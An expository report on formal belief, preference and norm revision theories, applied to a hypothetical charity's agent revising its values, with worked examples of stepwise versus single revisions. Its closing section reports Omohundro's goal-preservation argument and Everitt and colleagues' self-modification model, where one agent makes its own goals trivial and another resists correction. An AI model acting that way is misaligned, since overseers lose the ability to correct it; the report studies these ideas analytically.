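Hansson, one of the developers of belief bases, published a model of preference change in 1995. It represents preferences as sentences that compare options, such as "A is at least as good as B". *From Belief Change to Preference Change* (Lang and van der Torre, 2008) explains that an agent in this model can accept a preference, give one up, add an option to those it is considering, or remove an option. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) explains that when the agent accepts a preference, its new ranking must include that preference, stay consistent, and otherwise resemble the old ranking as closely as possible.

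Suppose the charity's agent ranks clinics above schools and schools above roads, and the trustees then tell it to rank roads above clinics. The agent can't just add this comparison, because that would make the ranking circular. Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, analyse the same problem for a streaming service that ranks three films. There are three possible repairs.

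| New ranking | Pairs reversed besides roads and clinics | Total reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Roads, clinics, schools | Schools and roads | 2 |
| Schools, roads, clinics | Clinics and schools | 2 |
| Roads, schools, clinics | Schools and roads, clinics and schools | 3 |

The total is called the Kendall tau distance, a standard measure of how far apart two rankings are. It rules out the complete reversal, which makes every change that either of the other repairs makes. Rott's proof about candidate belief sets does not apply to rankings here because only pairwise comparisons count as changes. If the agent also counted every sentence that follows from its comparisons, the problem would return. For example, the complete reversal preserves the sentence "roads are below clinics, or schools are above clinics", which the first repair loses.

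The two smaller repairs are the same size, but if the budget covers only one kind of project, schools get all of it after one repair and none of it after the other.

Haret and Wallner adapt six AGM postulates to rankings, and all six can hold if the agent may answer with a set of rankings. As with beliefs, the amnesic policy satisfies them all. A set of rankings is also awkward to revise again. The agent began with one statement of its preferences and now has two rival ones. They share only the comparison "roads above clinics", and a statement of that comparison alone would allow the complete reversal again. Haret and Wallner prove that this difficulty arises for every distance measure that meets four mild conditions, and they conjecture that only the amnesic policy always avoids it.

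To reach a single ranking, Haret and Wallner have the agent order its comparisons by how strongly it holds them. The agent starts with the new comparison and every old one that plays no part in the conflict. It then goes through the old comparisons between neighbours in the ranking, from strongest to weakest, and restores each one unless doing so would create a circle. If the charity's agent holds "clinics above schools" more strongly than "schools above roads", it ends with roads, clinics, schools. They prove that a method satisfies their four postulates for single rankings exactly when it works this way.

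These four postulates exclude amnesia, because comparisons outside the conflict always survive. If libraries had been fourth on the charity's list, they would stay fourth. But a conflict can involve the whole list. Suppose an agent ranks ten options and has to put the last above the first. Every comparison is then part of the conflict, and the procedure drops the weakest comparison between neighbours. If that comparison is between the fifth and sixth options, the bottom five move above the top five, which reverses 25 of the 45 pairs, whereas moving the last option to the top would have reversed only nine.

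Which revision is smallest also depends on how change is measured. With libraries in fourth place, the agent could satisfy the trustees by moving clinics to the bottom. This changes the score of only one option but reverses three pairs, while another repair reverses only two. Grüne-Yanoff prefers to count pairs, arguing that the number of changed comparisons better reflects the size of the revision.

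### Revising a code of rules

*Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) surveys formal theories of changing law. In the AGM approach, enacting a rule corresponds to expansion, amending a code to revision, and striking out a rule to contraction. In one example, a regulation states that Brasília is the capital of Brazil and that the federal administration must be in the capital. A lawmaker then enacts a rule that the administration must be in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule is consistent with each old rule alone but contradicts the two together. Removing either old rule, or both, would resolve the contradiction.

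Lawyers have maxims for such conflicts: a higher law defeats a lower one, a later law defeats an earlier one, and a specific law defeats a general one. Rank takes priority over the other two, but when a later general rule conflicts with an earlier specific one, the maxims may give no answer. Alchourrón and Makinson proposed ordering the code and using that order to rank the remainders, which can single out one result. Entrenchment is an ordering that was later used for the same purpose with beliefs.

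Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2016), in *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules*, represent each rule as a condition paired with what the rule requires when that condition holds. They replace ordinary logical consequence with input/output logic, which is used to derive what the rules require in given circumstances. They find that results about belief bases generally also hold for bases of rules, while AGM's results about logically closed sets are much harder to transfer. The six basic postulates for contraction are consistent in some input/output logics but not others, and Recovery is the postulate notorious for causing problems.

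Suppose the charity's agent has the rule "acknowledge every application" and gives up the consequence "acknowledge late applications". It can keep "acknowledge applications that arrive on time". If it later readopts the rule about late applications, it has a rule for each case, and Recovery requires that it get the general rule back. A logic called basic output allows reasoning by cases, so the two rules combine into the general one. Recovery fails in a weaker logic, simple-minded output, because it does not allow reasoning by cases. Recovery already gave odd results for beliefs, so its failure is a weak objection to using the rest of the theory for rules.

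Maranhão and colleagues show that two codes with the same consequences can respond differently to the same amendment, as belief bases can. Suppose one charity has the rules "fund households below the poverty line" and "the line is 900 a month". Another has those two rules and a third, "fund households on less than 900 a month". The two codes require the same grants. If both charities lower the line to 700, a household on 800 loses its claim under the first code but keeps it under the second because of the third rule.

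### New beliefs can change what an agent wants

Some changes in preference don't change the agent's basic values. In an example from Lang and van der Torre, someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants to. Only this person's belief about the fish has changed, since they still rank eating fresh sushi above eating nothing, and eating nothing above eating bad sushi.

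Lang and van der Torre's model ranks possible situations twice, once by plausibility and once by preference. The agent wants something if it prefers the most plausible situations in which that thing happens to the most plausible ones in which it doesn't. News changes the plausibility ranking but not the preference ranking. They contrast this with changes in the world, as when rain puts someone off a walk, and changes in taste, as when someone grows tired of a brand of mustard. Of the three, only a change in taste alters the standard by which the agent judges situations.

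Their model has its own postulates, and whether they hold depends on how the agent revises its beliefs. One postulate is that an agent that wants something to be true should still want it after learning that it is true. This can fail if the agent forgets too much about the alternatives. Suppose the charity's agent would most like a depot in the village with a usable road, but wants the depot in town because it expects lorries to ruin the road if the depot is in the village. It then learns that the depot is in town. Suppose it accepts this but also comes to treat all the alternatives as equally likely. A village depot with a usable road then seems as likely as one with a ruined road. If the agent judges each location by its best plausible case, it now wants the depot in the village, even though its ranking of complete situations has not changed.

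So a successor that makes different requests may still have the old values, and an agent that wants to preserve its behaviour has to protect its beliefs too. The distinction also depends on vocabulary. Lang and van der Torre point out that if the language has a term for eating but not for freshness, the sushi example does look like a change in preferences over situations.

### Values can conflict without contradiction

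AGM revision removes beliefs only to avoid contradiction. The charity's top two rules, to fund the greatest need first and to spread grants across all districts, conflict whenever the neediest families all live in one valley. Both can still be good rules, and the agent does not have to delete either. Carpentier recounts in *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts* that the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen similarly concluded, late in his career, that the principle of non-contradiction does not apply to norms, so a conflict between them is not a logical impossibility. Bernard Williams argued in the 1960s that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief. Someone who finds that two of their beliefs contradict each other has a reason to drop one, while someone who can keep only one of two promises can reasonably regret breaking the other.

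Maranhão and colleagues describe an approach that suits this better. It keeps both rules and changes which one takes priority in certain circumstances. During a flood, the charity's agent might put need ahead of spreading grants evenly, while still spreading them evenly in ordinary years.

AGM can go wrong in two ways when applied directly to principles. If the agent treats every conflict as a contradiction, it deletes values that it only needed to outweigh. If it treats no conflict as a contradiction, Vacuity lets it keep adding values without counting any as lost. But the charity's budget is fixed, so a ninth aim takes money from the other eight, even though all eight remain on the list. The theory is better suited to a final ranking, because a ranking can't contain both "roads above clinics" and "clinics above roads".

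### It is unclear what could oblige an agent to accept a value

The Success postulate requires an agent to accept every new sentence it revises by. With beliefs, evidence can justify this. For example, the agent learns that the post office is shut because somebody saw that it was. In law, the justification is the lawmaker's authority, and Haret and Wallner likewise assume that new preferences come from an authoritative source. An agent that revises its own values may have neither evidence nor an authority to justify accepting the new ones.

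Experience is another candidate. Grüne-Yanoff describes a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, tries the Afghan and Chinese menus again, and finds that she now prefers Chinese to Afghan. She already has the new preference, so she only has to decide how to make the others fit. But an agent can disown a preference it discovers in itself. A recovering alcoholic who notices a preference for a drink over an evening with the family has no reason to revise other preferences to fit it.

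The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several operations that relax Success. In semi-revision, the agent weighs the new sentence against its old ones and may reject it. In selective revision, the agent may accept just part of it. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent rejects any input that contradicts a protected core of its beliefs.

The charity's agent could put "let nobody starve" in a protected core and refuse every instruction that contradicts it, but it could then never correct a mistake in the core. An instruction to judge hunger by the eloquence of applicants' letters would still pass the screen, because it doesn't contradict the core, even though it could change who gets food. Semi-revision avoids a permanent core, but it needs a way to compare a proposed value with the values it would displace. An agent that uses its present values for this comparison will tend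 to reject whatever departs from them.

### Resistance to removal is different from importance

Entrenchment records how reluctant an agent is to give up a belief, and the encyclopedia explains it by the belief's usefulness in inquiry or deliberation. Neither reluctance nor usefulness measures moral importance. For example, "the agent should feed the family" implies "the agent should feed the family, or the office needs paint". The formal condition called Dominance therefore requires the second sentence to be at least as entrenched as the first, though nobody would call it as important. Another condition, Maximality, allows only logical truths to be the most entrenched, which excludes every value, including a ban on torture.

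People's preferences show the same difference. Grüne-Yanoff observes that people find it hard to shed appetites and addictions even after committing to do so. In the charity's agent, "reject late applications" might be hard to remove because a dozen scheduling rules depend on it, while "treat applicants kindly" might be easy to drop because nothing else depends on it. AGM protects more entrenched beliefs, so it would favour the deadline over kindness here. The agent could try to rank its values by moral importance instead, as far as the formal conditions allow, but the theory doesn't require this.

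*Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (Synthese, June 2026) develops a theory in which an agent keeps its more trusted preferences fixed and makes the smallest change to the rest. Suppose the agent learns that some event has occurred. If it trusts its earlier preferences about what to choose given that event, along with its preferences among outcomes that do not depend on events, exactly one revision is possible. This revision agrees with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for adjusting probabilities to evidence. If the agent instead trusts certain commitments that it made without regard to the event, the result can differ systematically from the Bayesian one. Two agents that follow the same principle of minimal change and receive the same news can therefore end up with different preferences, depending on what each chooses to trust.

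### The case for conservatism about values

Grüne-Yanoff defends conservatism as a default, meaning that an agent is justified in keeping a preference that is consistent with its other preferences until something defeats it. Reasons against the preference defeat it if they are better than the reasons for it, or if they are equally good and the agent could drop the preference consistently.

Grüne-Yanoff gives three arguments. Revising preferences takes effort, both to work out which ones must change and to live up to the new ones. Old preferences also store the results of past reasoning that the agent may no longer remember. And people need some stability to plan and to remain the people they are.

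The effort of changing a preference does not show that the old preference was right. The argument from past reasoning gives some reason to think it was. Suppose nobody remembers why the charity has a rule against cash grants. The charity may have adopted it after a fraud, and an agent that deletes it may have to learn the same lesson again. But the charity might equally have inherited a rule against helping unmarried mothers. Nobody remembers the reason for that rule either, and it contradicts nothing else on the list. Conservatism lets the agent keep both rules until it has a sufficient reason against one. A standing commitment deserves some weight, but how much should depend on how the agent came to have it and who has relied on it since.

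Because of the defeat clause, conservatism does not preserve mistakes the agent has recognised, but minimal change can still preserve a mistake after the first sign of trouble. Suppose the agent had ranked clinics, schools and roads by how visible each project was to donors. The instruction to put roads above clinics might be its first indication that visibility was the wrong standard. If it ranked the projects by how many people they help instead, the order might reverse completely, which the rule of smallest change would not allow. Grüne-Yanoff acknowledges a related weakness in Hansson's model, which cannot easily represent the condition that if one preference changes, another must change with it. For example, if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, a reason to prefer Chinese food to the food at one may also be a reason to prefer it to the food at the other.

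### Reflective equilibrium and Neurath's boat

Moral philosophers have a less conservative method of revising values piece by piece. Nelson Goodman described it for rules of inference in 1955, and John Rawls named it reflective equilibrium and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from confident judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment clash, the person revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together.

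Reflective equilibrium has no Success postulate, because neither a new principle nor an old judgment wins automatically. It also doesn't aim to minimise change. Rawls distinguished between making minor corrections to a person's existing views and testing those views against rival conceptions of justice and the arguments for them. Such testing can change the person's views radically. Richard Brandt objected that a person who starts with prejudices may only rearrange them into a coherent set. Rival theories and outside arguments give the person more chances to notice a prejudice, but the person still judges those arguments partly by what they already find credible.

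The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. They can never take it apart in dry dock, so when they remove one beam they have to stand on others. Quine made the image famous. It applies to values as well, because an agent that discarded all its standards at once would have none left with which to choose new ones.

Neurath's image of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea supports replacing standards a few at a time, but it does not imply that the old ship survives. Neurath thought the sailors could eventually give it an entirely new shape. Unlike the ship, software has something like a dry dock, because someone can build and test an agent's replacement while the agent keeps running. The tester still needs a standard for judging the replacement, as with Koch's trials on an isolated copy.

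## Do many small revisions end where one large revision would?

When an agent revises its standards a few at a time, where it ends up depends on how it reorders its priorities after each step. AGM theory has no rule for this reordering, but logicians have proposed several since the 1990s. Under one of the least disputed, many small revisions lead to the same beliefs as one large revision if no later step overturns an earlier one. Otherwise the results can differ, and either approach may lose an old value that the other keeps.

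### What AGM leaves open

When an AGM agent accepts p, the most plausible worlds in which p is true determine its new beliefs, but not how it should now rank all the other worlds. It needs that ranking for its next revision. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) describes this gap as the reason logicians began to study iterated revision, in which the ordering left by one revision guides the next.

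The postulates do settle one kind of series. Suppose the agent accepts p, and q is compatible with everything it then believes. By Vacuity it keeps all those beliefs and adds q. By Superexpansion and Subexpansion, the result is the same as if it had accepted "p and q" in a single revision:

If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗(p ∧ q)

If the charity's agent learns that the post office is shut and then that the bridge is open, it ends with the same beliefs as if it had learned both at once, unless the first news had made it believe the bridge was closed. *Parallel Belief Revision* (Delgrande and Jin, 2012) cites a remark by Nayak and colleagues that this is the only interesting result AGM yields about series of revisions. The result does not cover the case that matters most for drift, in which the second change conflicts with the outcome of the first.

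### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl published the final version of four further postulates in 1997. In these postulates, revision applies to the agent's whole state, including its ordering of worlds, so two agents with the same beliefs can respond differently to the same news. In the table, K stands for that whole state, and an equals sign means the resulting beliefs are the same. A "p-world" is a world where p is true. Each condition on beliefs is equivalent to the condition on the ordering beside it.

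| Postulate | Condition on beliefs | Condition on the ordering after accepting p |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q | The p-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If q implies ¬p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q | The not-p-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If p ∈ K∗q, then p ∈ (K∗p)∗q | A p-world that ranked above a not-p-world still does. |
| C4 | If ¬p ∉ K∗q, then ¬p ∉ (K∗p)∗q | A p-world that ranked at least as high as a not-p-world still does. |

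Under C1, an agent that learns that some post office is shut, and then that the valley post office is shut, ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only the second fact. C3 and C4 ensure that accepting p doesn't count against p later. Together, the four conditions allow the p-worlds to move up relative to the rest, by an unspecified amount, but keep the order within each group the same.

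### Natural and lexicographic revision

When an agent revises its beliefs to accept p, Craig Boutilier's natural revision moves the p-worlds, the possible worlds where p is true, as little as possible. It puts the best p-worlds at the top of the agent's ranking and leaves every other world where it was. Abhaya Nayak's lexicographic revision moves the p-worlds as far as possible, so that they all rank above every world where p is false. Booth and Meyer describe natural revision as the most conservative policy that satisfies the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, and lexicographic revision as the least conservative.

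Natural revision is therefore the obvious way to apply minimum mutilation to an ordering. Rott objects that sets of changed beliefs do not identify a smallest change, but changes to an ordering do, so natural revision is also a reply to that objection. However, an example from Darwiche and Pearl, which Rott retells, counts against natural revision. An agent with no opinions learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and finally that Fred is not a bird.

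| News | Order under natural revision, best first | Order under lexicographic revision, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Fred is a bird | Birds of any colour; non-birds of any colour | The same |
| Fred is red | Red bird; other bird; non-birds of any colour | Red bird; red non-bird; other bird; other non-bird |
| Fred is not a bird | The agent has no opinion on Fred's colour | The agent believes that Fred is red |

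Under natural revision, the agent stops believing that Fred is red, although nothing it learned counts against that belief. When it learned that Fred was red, it promoted only the most plausible red world, in which Fred is a bird. The world in which Fred is a red non-bird stayed level with those in which he is a non-bird of another colour, so the agent had no reason to prefer it after learning that Fred was not a bird.

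Natural revision can also hold on to old beliefs for too long. In another of Rott's examples, an agent believes that Barney is French or Flemish, learns that he is not French, and then learns that he is not Flemish. Under natural revision, the agent concludes that he is French. It keeps the original belief that he is French or Flemish and gives up the more recent report that he is not French. Natural revision always accepts a new belief but gives it the lowest level of entrenchment, so the agent gives it up first in the next conflict.

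Rott's Observation 3 generalises the complaint. Temporal coherence requires that how recently an agent learned something should bear in some systematic way on how firmly the agent holds it. An agent violates this requirement if its state includes the ordering that guides its revisions and it changes that ordering as little as possible, because it then gives its newest belief complete priority on arrival and almost none afterwards.

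Lexicographic revision is coherent in this respect because newer information always outranks older information, but this also has a drawback. Booth and Meyer describe a visitor to a wildlife park who sees a creature that is plainly red but too far away to identify. A local tells the visitor that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature comes closer and is clearly not a bird. Under lexicographic revision, the visitor trusts the local's rule because it is newer than the observation that the creature is red, and concludes that the creature was never red. An agent that revised its values this way would let any accepted change outrank all its original standards.

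Booth and Meyer propose an intermediate policy called restrained revision. The agent moves the best p-worlds to the top, as in natural revision, and uses p only to break ties among the remaining worlds. The agent then keeps its beliefs about both Fred's colour and the creature's.

### An old value and two changes

The following calculation is original to this report. Let v be an old value, "fund those in greatest need first", and let a and b be two changes that the trustees ask the charity's agent to make. The rules for revision are the same as before, but the agent now ranks complete policies by how readily it would adopt them, instead of ranking worlds by plausibility.

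At first the agent judges need from income forms, and nobody visits applicants. Change a is to stop asking for the forms, and change b is to visit every applicant at home. With only change a, the agent has no measure of need and funds people in order of arrival. With only change b, the staff have to handle both forms and visits and run out of time, so the agent again funds people in order of arrival. With both changes, visits replace the forms and the agent can still fund by need, but it is reluctant to overhaul the whole procedure. It ranks the combinations as follows, with the remaining four tied for last.

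| Order 1 | v: need first | a: no forms | b: home visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the agent uses natural revision and accepts a. The best policy with a is policy 2, which moves to the top, so the agent loses v. It then accepts b. The best policy with b is policy 3, because policy 4 has not moved. The agent now visits every applicant, brings back the forms, and funds people in order of arrival. If it had accepted "a and b" in one revision, it would have moved to policy 4 and kept v.

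A different pair of changes gives the opposite result. Suppose the agent starts with both forms and visits. Change a is again to stop the forms, but b is now to stop the visits. Either source is enough to judge need, so each change alone leaves v in place. With neither source, funding by need is unworkable, and the agent ranks it at the bottom with the other remaining combinations.

| Order 2 | v: need first | a: no forms | b: no visits |
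|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

Natural revision by a leads to policy 2, and then revision by b leads to policy 3. The agent keeps v only because it has brought back the forms. With a single revision by "a and b", the agent arrives at policy 4 and loses v.

| | Natural revision by a, then b | Lexicographic revision by a, then b | One revision by "a and b" |
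|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Not v, not a, b | v, a, b | v, a, b |
| Order 2 | v, not a, b | Not v, a, b | Not v, a, b |

Neither route is safer for v in general. The stepwise route can lose v when two changes are each harmful alone but offset each other when made together, a case in which a single revision would keep v. If the changes are harmful only in combination, a single revision loses v, while natural revision keeps it by failing to make one of them.

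Restrained revision gives the same results as natural revision here, because none of the policies that matter are tied. In Booth and Meyer's terms, a and b "counteract", meaning that accepting either one leads the agent to reject the other. Under restrained revision, an agent that accepts two such changes in turn always ends up rejecting the earlier one. Darwiche and Pearl considered this rule but decided against it because of a murder case in which detectives believe that exactly one of John and Mary is guilty, then get persuasive evidence against John, and then against Mary. Darwiche and Pearl think the detectives should conclude that both are guilty. Booth and Meyer reply that this assumes recent information deserves priority, which is not always true, as the wildlife park example shows.

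For the charity, the answer depends on what the trustees meant. If they meant b to replace a, the agent is right to bring back the forms. If they wanted both, the agent has disobeyed them without ever refusing an instruction.

### When the two routes must agree

Lexicographic revision by a and then by b gives the same beliefs as a single revision by "a and b" whenever a and b are jointly consistent. After the agent accepts a, every a-world ranks above every world where a is false, and the a-worlds keep their original order among themselves. Since a and b are consistent, some b-worlds are also a-worlds, and these rank above all the other b-worlds. The best b-worlds are therefore the worlds that ranked highest in the original order among those where both a and b are true. A single revision by "a and b" selects the same worlds. The same holds for any number of jointly consistent changes, and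 the sequence in which the agent accepts them does not affect its final beliefs.

Under natural revision, an agent that accepts a and then b ends with K∗(a ∧ b) if b is compatible with the outcome of accepting a, by the AGM result above. If b conflicts with that outcome, the agent ends with K∗b, as if it had never accepted a. Booth and Meyer give this second rule as the defining postulate of natural revision. Lexicographic revision also gives one of these two results, but it discards a only if a and b are logically inconsistent.

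More generally, under any policy that satisfies C1, a series of revisions of any length can lead to different beliefs than a single combined revision only if the agent has stopped accepting at least one of the earlier changes. If the agent still accepts every change at the end, its final beliefs correspond to the best worlds in which all the changes hold. C1 preserves the order among worlds where the accepted sentence is true, so none of the revisions has changed the order among worlds where all the changes hold. A single revision by all the changes together would therefore have picked out the same best worlds at the start.

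Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, call C1 fairly uncontroversial, so it gives reasonably firm grounds for doubting that small steps are inherently gentler. If small steps and a large one start from the same ordering and leave the same changes in place, the same old values survive. *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (2018) adds that under natural, lexicographic and restrained revision, an agent's beliefs after two revisions are fully determined by how it would originally have responded to single ones.

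The result assumes the list of changes is fixed beforehand. An agent that revises its own values may choose the second change by the standards it holds after the first. After switching to order of arrival, for example, the charity's agent might decide to buy a faster letter-sorting machine instead of starting home visits. The series of changes would then be different, and the comparison with a single revision by a and b would no longer apply.

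### Reversing a change

Stepwise change has an advantage if the agent can take a bad step back. C2 provides for this. Suppose the agent at first accepts the negation of a, then accepts a, and then accepts the negation again. By C2, the final beliefs are the same as if it had only accepted the negation, and since it held that already, they are its original beliefs:

(K∗a)∗¬a = K∗¬a = K

In Order 1, the agent stops using forms and v disappears. When the trustees restore the forms, the agent looks for the best policy with forms. The ranking of these policies has not changed, so policy 1 is still the best and v returns. The agent's beliefs lack v in the meantime but suffer no lasting harm.

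The agent can return to its original beliefs only because its ordering still contains the information that its beliefs have lost. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* proves that C2 is inconsistent with AGM if revision depends on the belief set alone. Suppose an agent accepts a contradiction, so that it believes every sentence, and then accepts a logical truth. C2 requires it to return to its original beliefs. But agents that started with different beliefs all have the same belief set after accepting the contradiction, and a fixed rule that uses only that set cannot return each of them to its own original beliefs. Darwiche and Pearl's later version avoids the inconsistency because those agents can still have different orderings.

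C2 also excludes persistent amnesia. Delgrande and Jin observe that the amnesic policy satisfies the AGM postulates and C1, C3 and C4, but violates C2. An amnesic agent that accepted a and then its negation would be left with only the negation and would not regain v.

This protection restores the agent's beliefs but not necessarily its whole ordering of worlds. Under lexicographic revision, for instance, the detour leaves every not-a-world above every a-world, which may not have been true before. The agent could therefore respond differently to some later change.

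C2 also covers only an immediate reversal. In the story of Fred, the agent accepted "Fred is a bird", then learned that Fred was red, and only later learned that he was not a bird. Under natural revision, it then lost the belief that Fred is red, which it would have kept had it never heard that he was a bird. Lexicographic revision avoids this loss. Accepting a leaves the not-a-worlds in the same order relative to one another, and each later change reorders them in the same way whether or not the agent once accepted a. When the agent finally rejects a, it has the beliefs it would have had if it had never accepted a, however many other changes came in between.

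### Accepting several changes at once

C2 can undo too much when the agent accepts several changes as one sentence. In Delgrande and Jin's example, someone who knows nothing about the guests at a party hears from a reliable source that Alice and Bob both went, and then learns that Alice did not. This contradicts the report, so C2 requires the person to return to the beliefs they would have had without the report, and they lose the belief that Bob went. Likewise, an agent that started with no opinions and accepted a vast body of knowledge as one long conjunction would lose all of it on finding the first error.

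Konieczny and Pino Pérez objected to C2 with a similar case, about a circuit with an adder and a multiplier. Delgrande and Jin defend the postulate, arguing that a person may reasonably drop everything a source told them once part of it proves false, if the error shows that the source is unreliable. They say the fault is that standard theories cannot distinguish one item of information with two parts from two items that arrive together.

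The proposed remedy, parallel revision, lets an agent revise by a set {a, b} as well as by the sentence "a and b". The agent's beliefs immediately afterwards are the same either way, but its ordering differs, so after revising by the set it is also disposed to keep a if it later has to reject b. An agent can therefore treat changes separately even if it makes them all at the same time. It could adopt a hundred new rules at once and later drop a single bad one, as long as it had accepted them as a hundred separate items.

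André Fuhrmann and Sven Ove Hansson had earlier studied the corresponding problem for giving up beliefs. In their package contraction, as Delgrande and Jin summarise it, an agent contracts by a set of sentences and must stop believing each of them. If the charity's agent gives up "the road is open" and "the bridge is open" as a package, it may still believe that at least one of the two is open. Contracting by the conjunction would require less, since the agent could keep one of the two beliefs, and contracting by "the road or the bridge is open" would require more, since the agent would have to give up that belief too. Contracting by a set therefore differs from contracting by a compound sentence, but package contraction does not cover what the agent should do next.

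Keeping the remaining half of a joint change isn't always good for older values. In Order 1, for example, the agent might replace forms with visits, and the trustees might then cancel the visits.

| How the agent accepted the changes | Policy after the trustees cancel the visits |
|---|---|
| As one sentence, "a and b" | Forms, no visits, need first |
| As the set {a, b} | No forms, no visits, order of arrival |
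| Lexicographically, a and then b | No forms, no visits, order of arrival |

By C2, the agent that accepted one sentence undoes both changes and recovers v. The other two agents keep a, which made sense only together with b, and lose v. All three had followed the same policy until the visits were cancelled.

Chandler and Booth object similarly to the strongest of Delgrande and Jin's postulates, which requires the agent to keep whatever part of the set is logically consistent with the later correction. Suppose the agent is convinced that a friend has arranged for the adder to work if and only if the multiplier does. If it then learns that the multiplier is broken, it should stop believing that the adder works, even though it is logically possible for the adder to work when the multiplier is broken.

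Chandler and Booth instead build the new ordering from the separate revisions. The agent works out how it would rank the worlds after accepting *a* alone and after accepting *b* alone. It merges the two rankings from the top down, at each stage taking the best remaining worlds from one or both. It then revises the merged ranking by "*a* and *b*". If the separate revisions are natural revisions and the agent takes from both rankings at each stage, this gives the right answer in both circuit cases. An agent that began with no opinion about the parts keeps its belief in the adder, and one that began with the belief about Bill's arrangement gives it up.

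They also give a parallel version of C2. If a later revision contradicts every member of the earlier set, it cancels the earlier revision completely. Otherwise, the postulate doesn't require cancellation. This is sensible for a package of value changes, because reversing all of them restores the old standards, while the result of reversing only some depends on how the agent thinks the changes are connected.

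### Changing by degrees

All these policies make the agent accept each change in full. Konieczny and Pino Pérez relax that requirement in *Improvement Operators*, defining changes that make a sentence more plausible without necessarily making the agent believe it. If the agent repeats the same improvement often enough, it comes to believe the sentence.

*Decrement Operators in Belief Change* (2019) describes improvement as splitting an AGM revision into several steps. By Konieczny and Pino Pérez's representation theorem, an agent that repeatedly improves by a single sentence p until it believes p ends up believing exactly what is true in all the best p-worlds of its original ordering. One ordinary revision by p would have produced the same beliefs.

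A simple scoring rule extends this to the charity's two changes. The rule illustrates gradual change but is not one of Konieczny and Pino Pérez's operators. It gives the first four policies in each order scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and all the others 4, with lower scores being better. In each round, it adds one point to every policy that lacks a, and one to every policy that lacks b.

| Rounds completed | Order 1 | Order 2 |
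|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent accepts v and neither change | The agent accepts v and neither change |
| 1 | Policies 1 and 2 tie: undecided on v and a | Policies 1 and 2 tie: accepts v, undecided on a |
| 2 | Policies 2 and 4 tie: accepts a, undecided on v and b | Policies 2 and 4 tie: accepts a, undecided on v and b |
| 3 | Policy 4: accepts v, a and b | Policy 4: accepts a and b, rejects v |

Both agents end up where one large revision by "a and b" would have taken them. With enough rounds, any policy that lacks either change ranks below every policy that has both, and the original order decides among those that have both. In Order 1, gradual change avoids the mistake that natural revision produced, because policy 4 rises from the start, not only after both changes take effect.

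The scoring rule also gives the same result if the agent considers b before a, since it only adds up points. *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision* makes it a postulate that order doesn't matter where newer information is no more reliable than older. This postulate seems reasonable for many changes of value, because a complaint that reaches the trustees on Friday is no more likely to be right than one that came on Monday.

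In Order 2 the agent still loses v, but it first spends a round undecided about v. If the agent or the trustees check on v after every round, they can stop there and reconsider whether to give up both the forms and the visits. A single revision takes the agent from accepting v to rejecting it without that stage.

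## Can an agent keep its values in place by checking each change itself?

An agent that changes gradually can check after each round that it still has the values that matter, and it may have its own reason to do so. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems tend to protect their goals, because a system is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions still pursue it. Suppose the charity's agent wants money to reach the neediest families and considers becoming an agent that wants tidy paperwork. It can predict that the new agent would send those families less money. That is a bad result by its present standard, so it declines the change.

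Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put this argument into mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current utility function (how it now scores outcomes).

### Three ways to value the future

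In their model, the agent and its surroundings take turns. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes in reply. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action, given everything that has happened so far. Its utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

score₁ + γ · score₂ + γ² · score₃ + …

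The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

Each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. An agent that does not modify itself chooses the same one again. Because the agent can make any change at any time, a proof that it will avoid harmful changes also covers agents with less ability to modify themselves.

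Everitt and colleagues compare three agents, which differ in how they estimate the value of the future.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its future actions to come from | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its current or its future policy | It makes its own goals trivial |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | It damages itself by accident |
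| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | It resists correction |

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent submits the command because the new function will give every future step the highest possible score. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as it does now whether or not it submits the command, so it might do either. The realistic agent sees that its successor would have no reason to win. Its current utility function gives fewer wins a lower score, so it doesn't submit the command.

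The proof for the realistic agent is by induction. Suppose the agent has so far chosen the best actions by its original utility function. Its next action includes the choice of its next policy. Choosing a policy that would respond badly to some percept lowers the expected total utility, because the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability. The best action therefore never includes such a policy, so the next policy also acts as well as possible by the original utility function. The same reasoning applies to each later policy.

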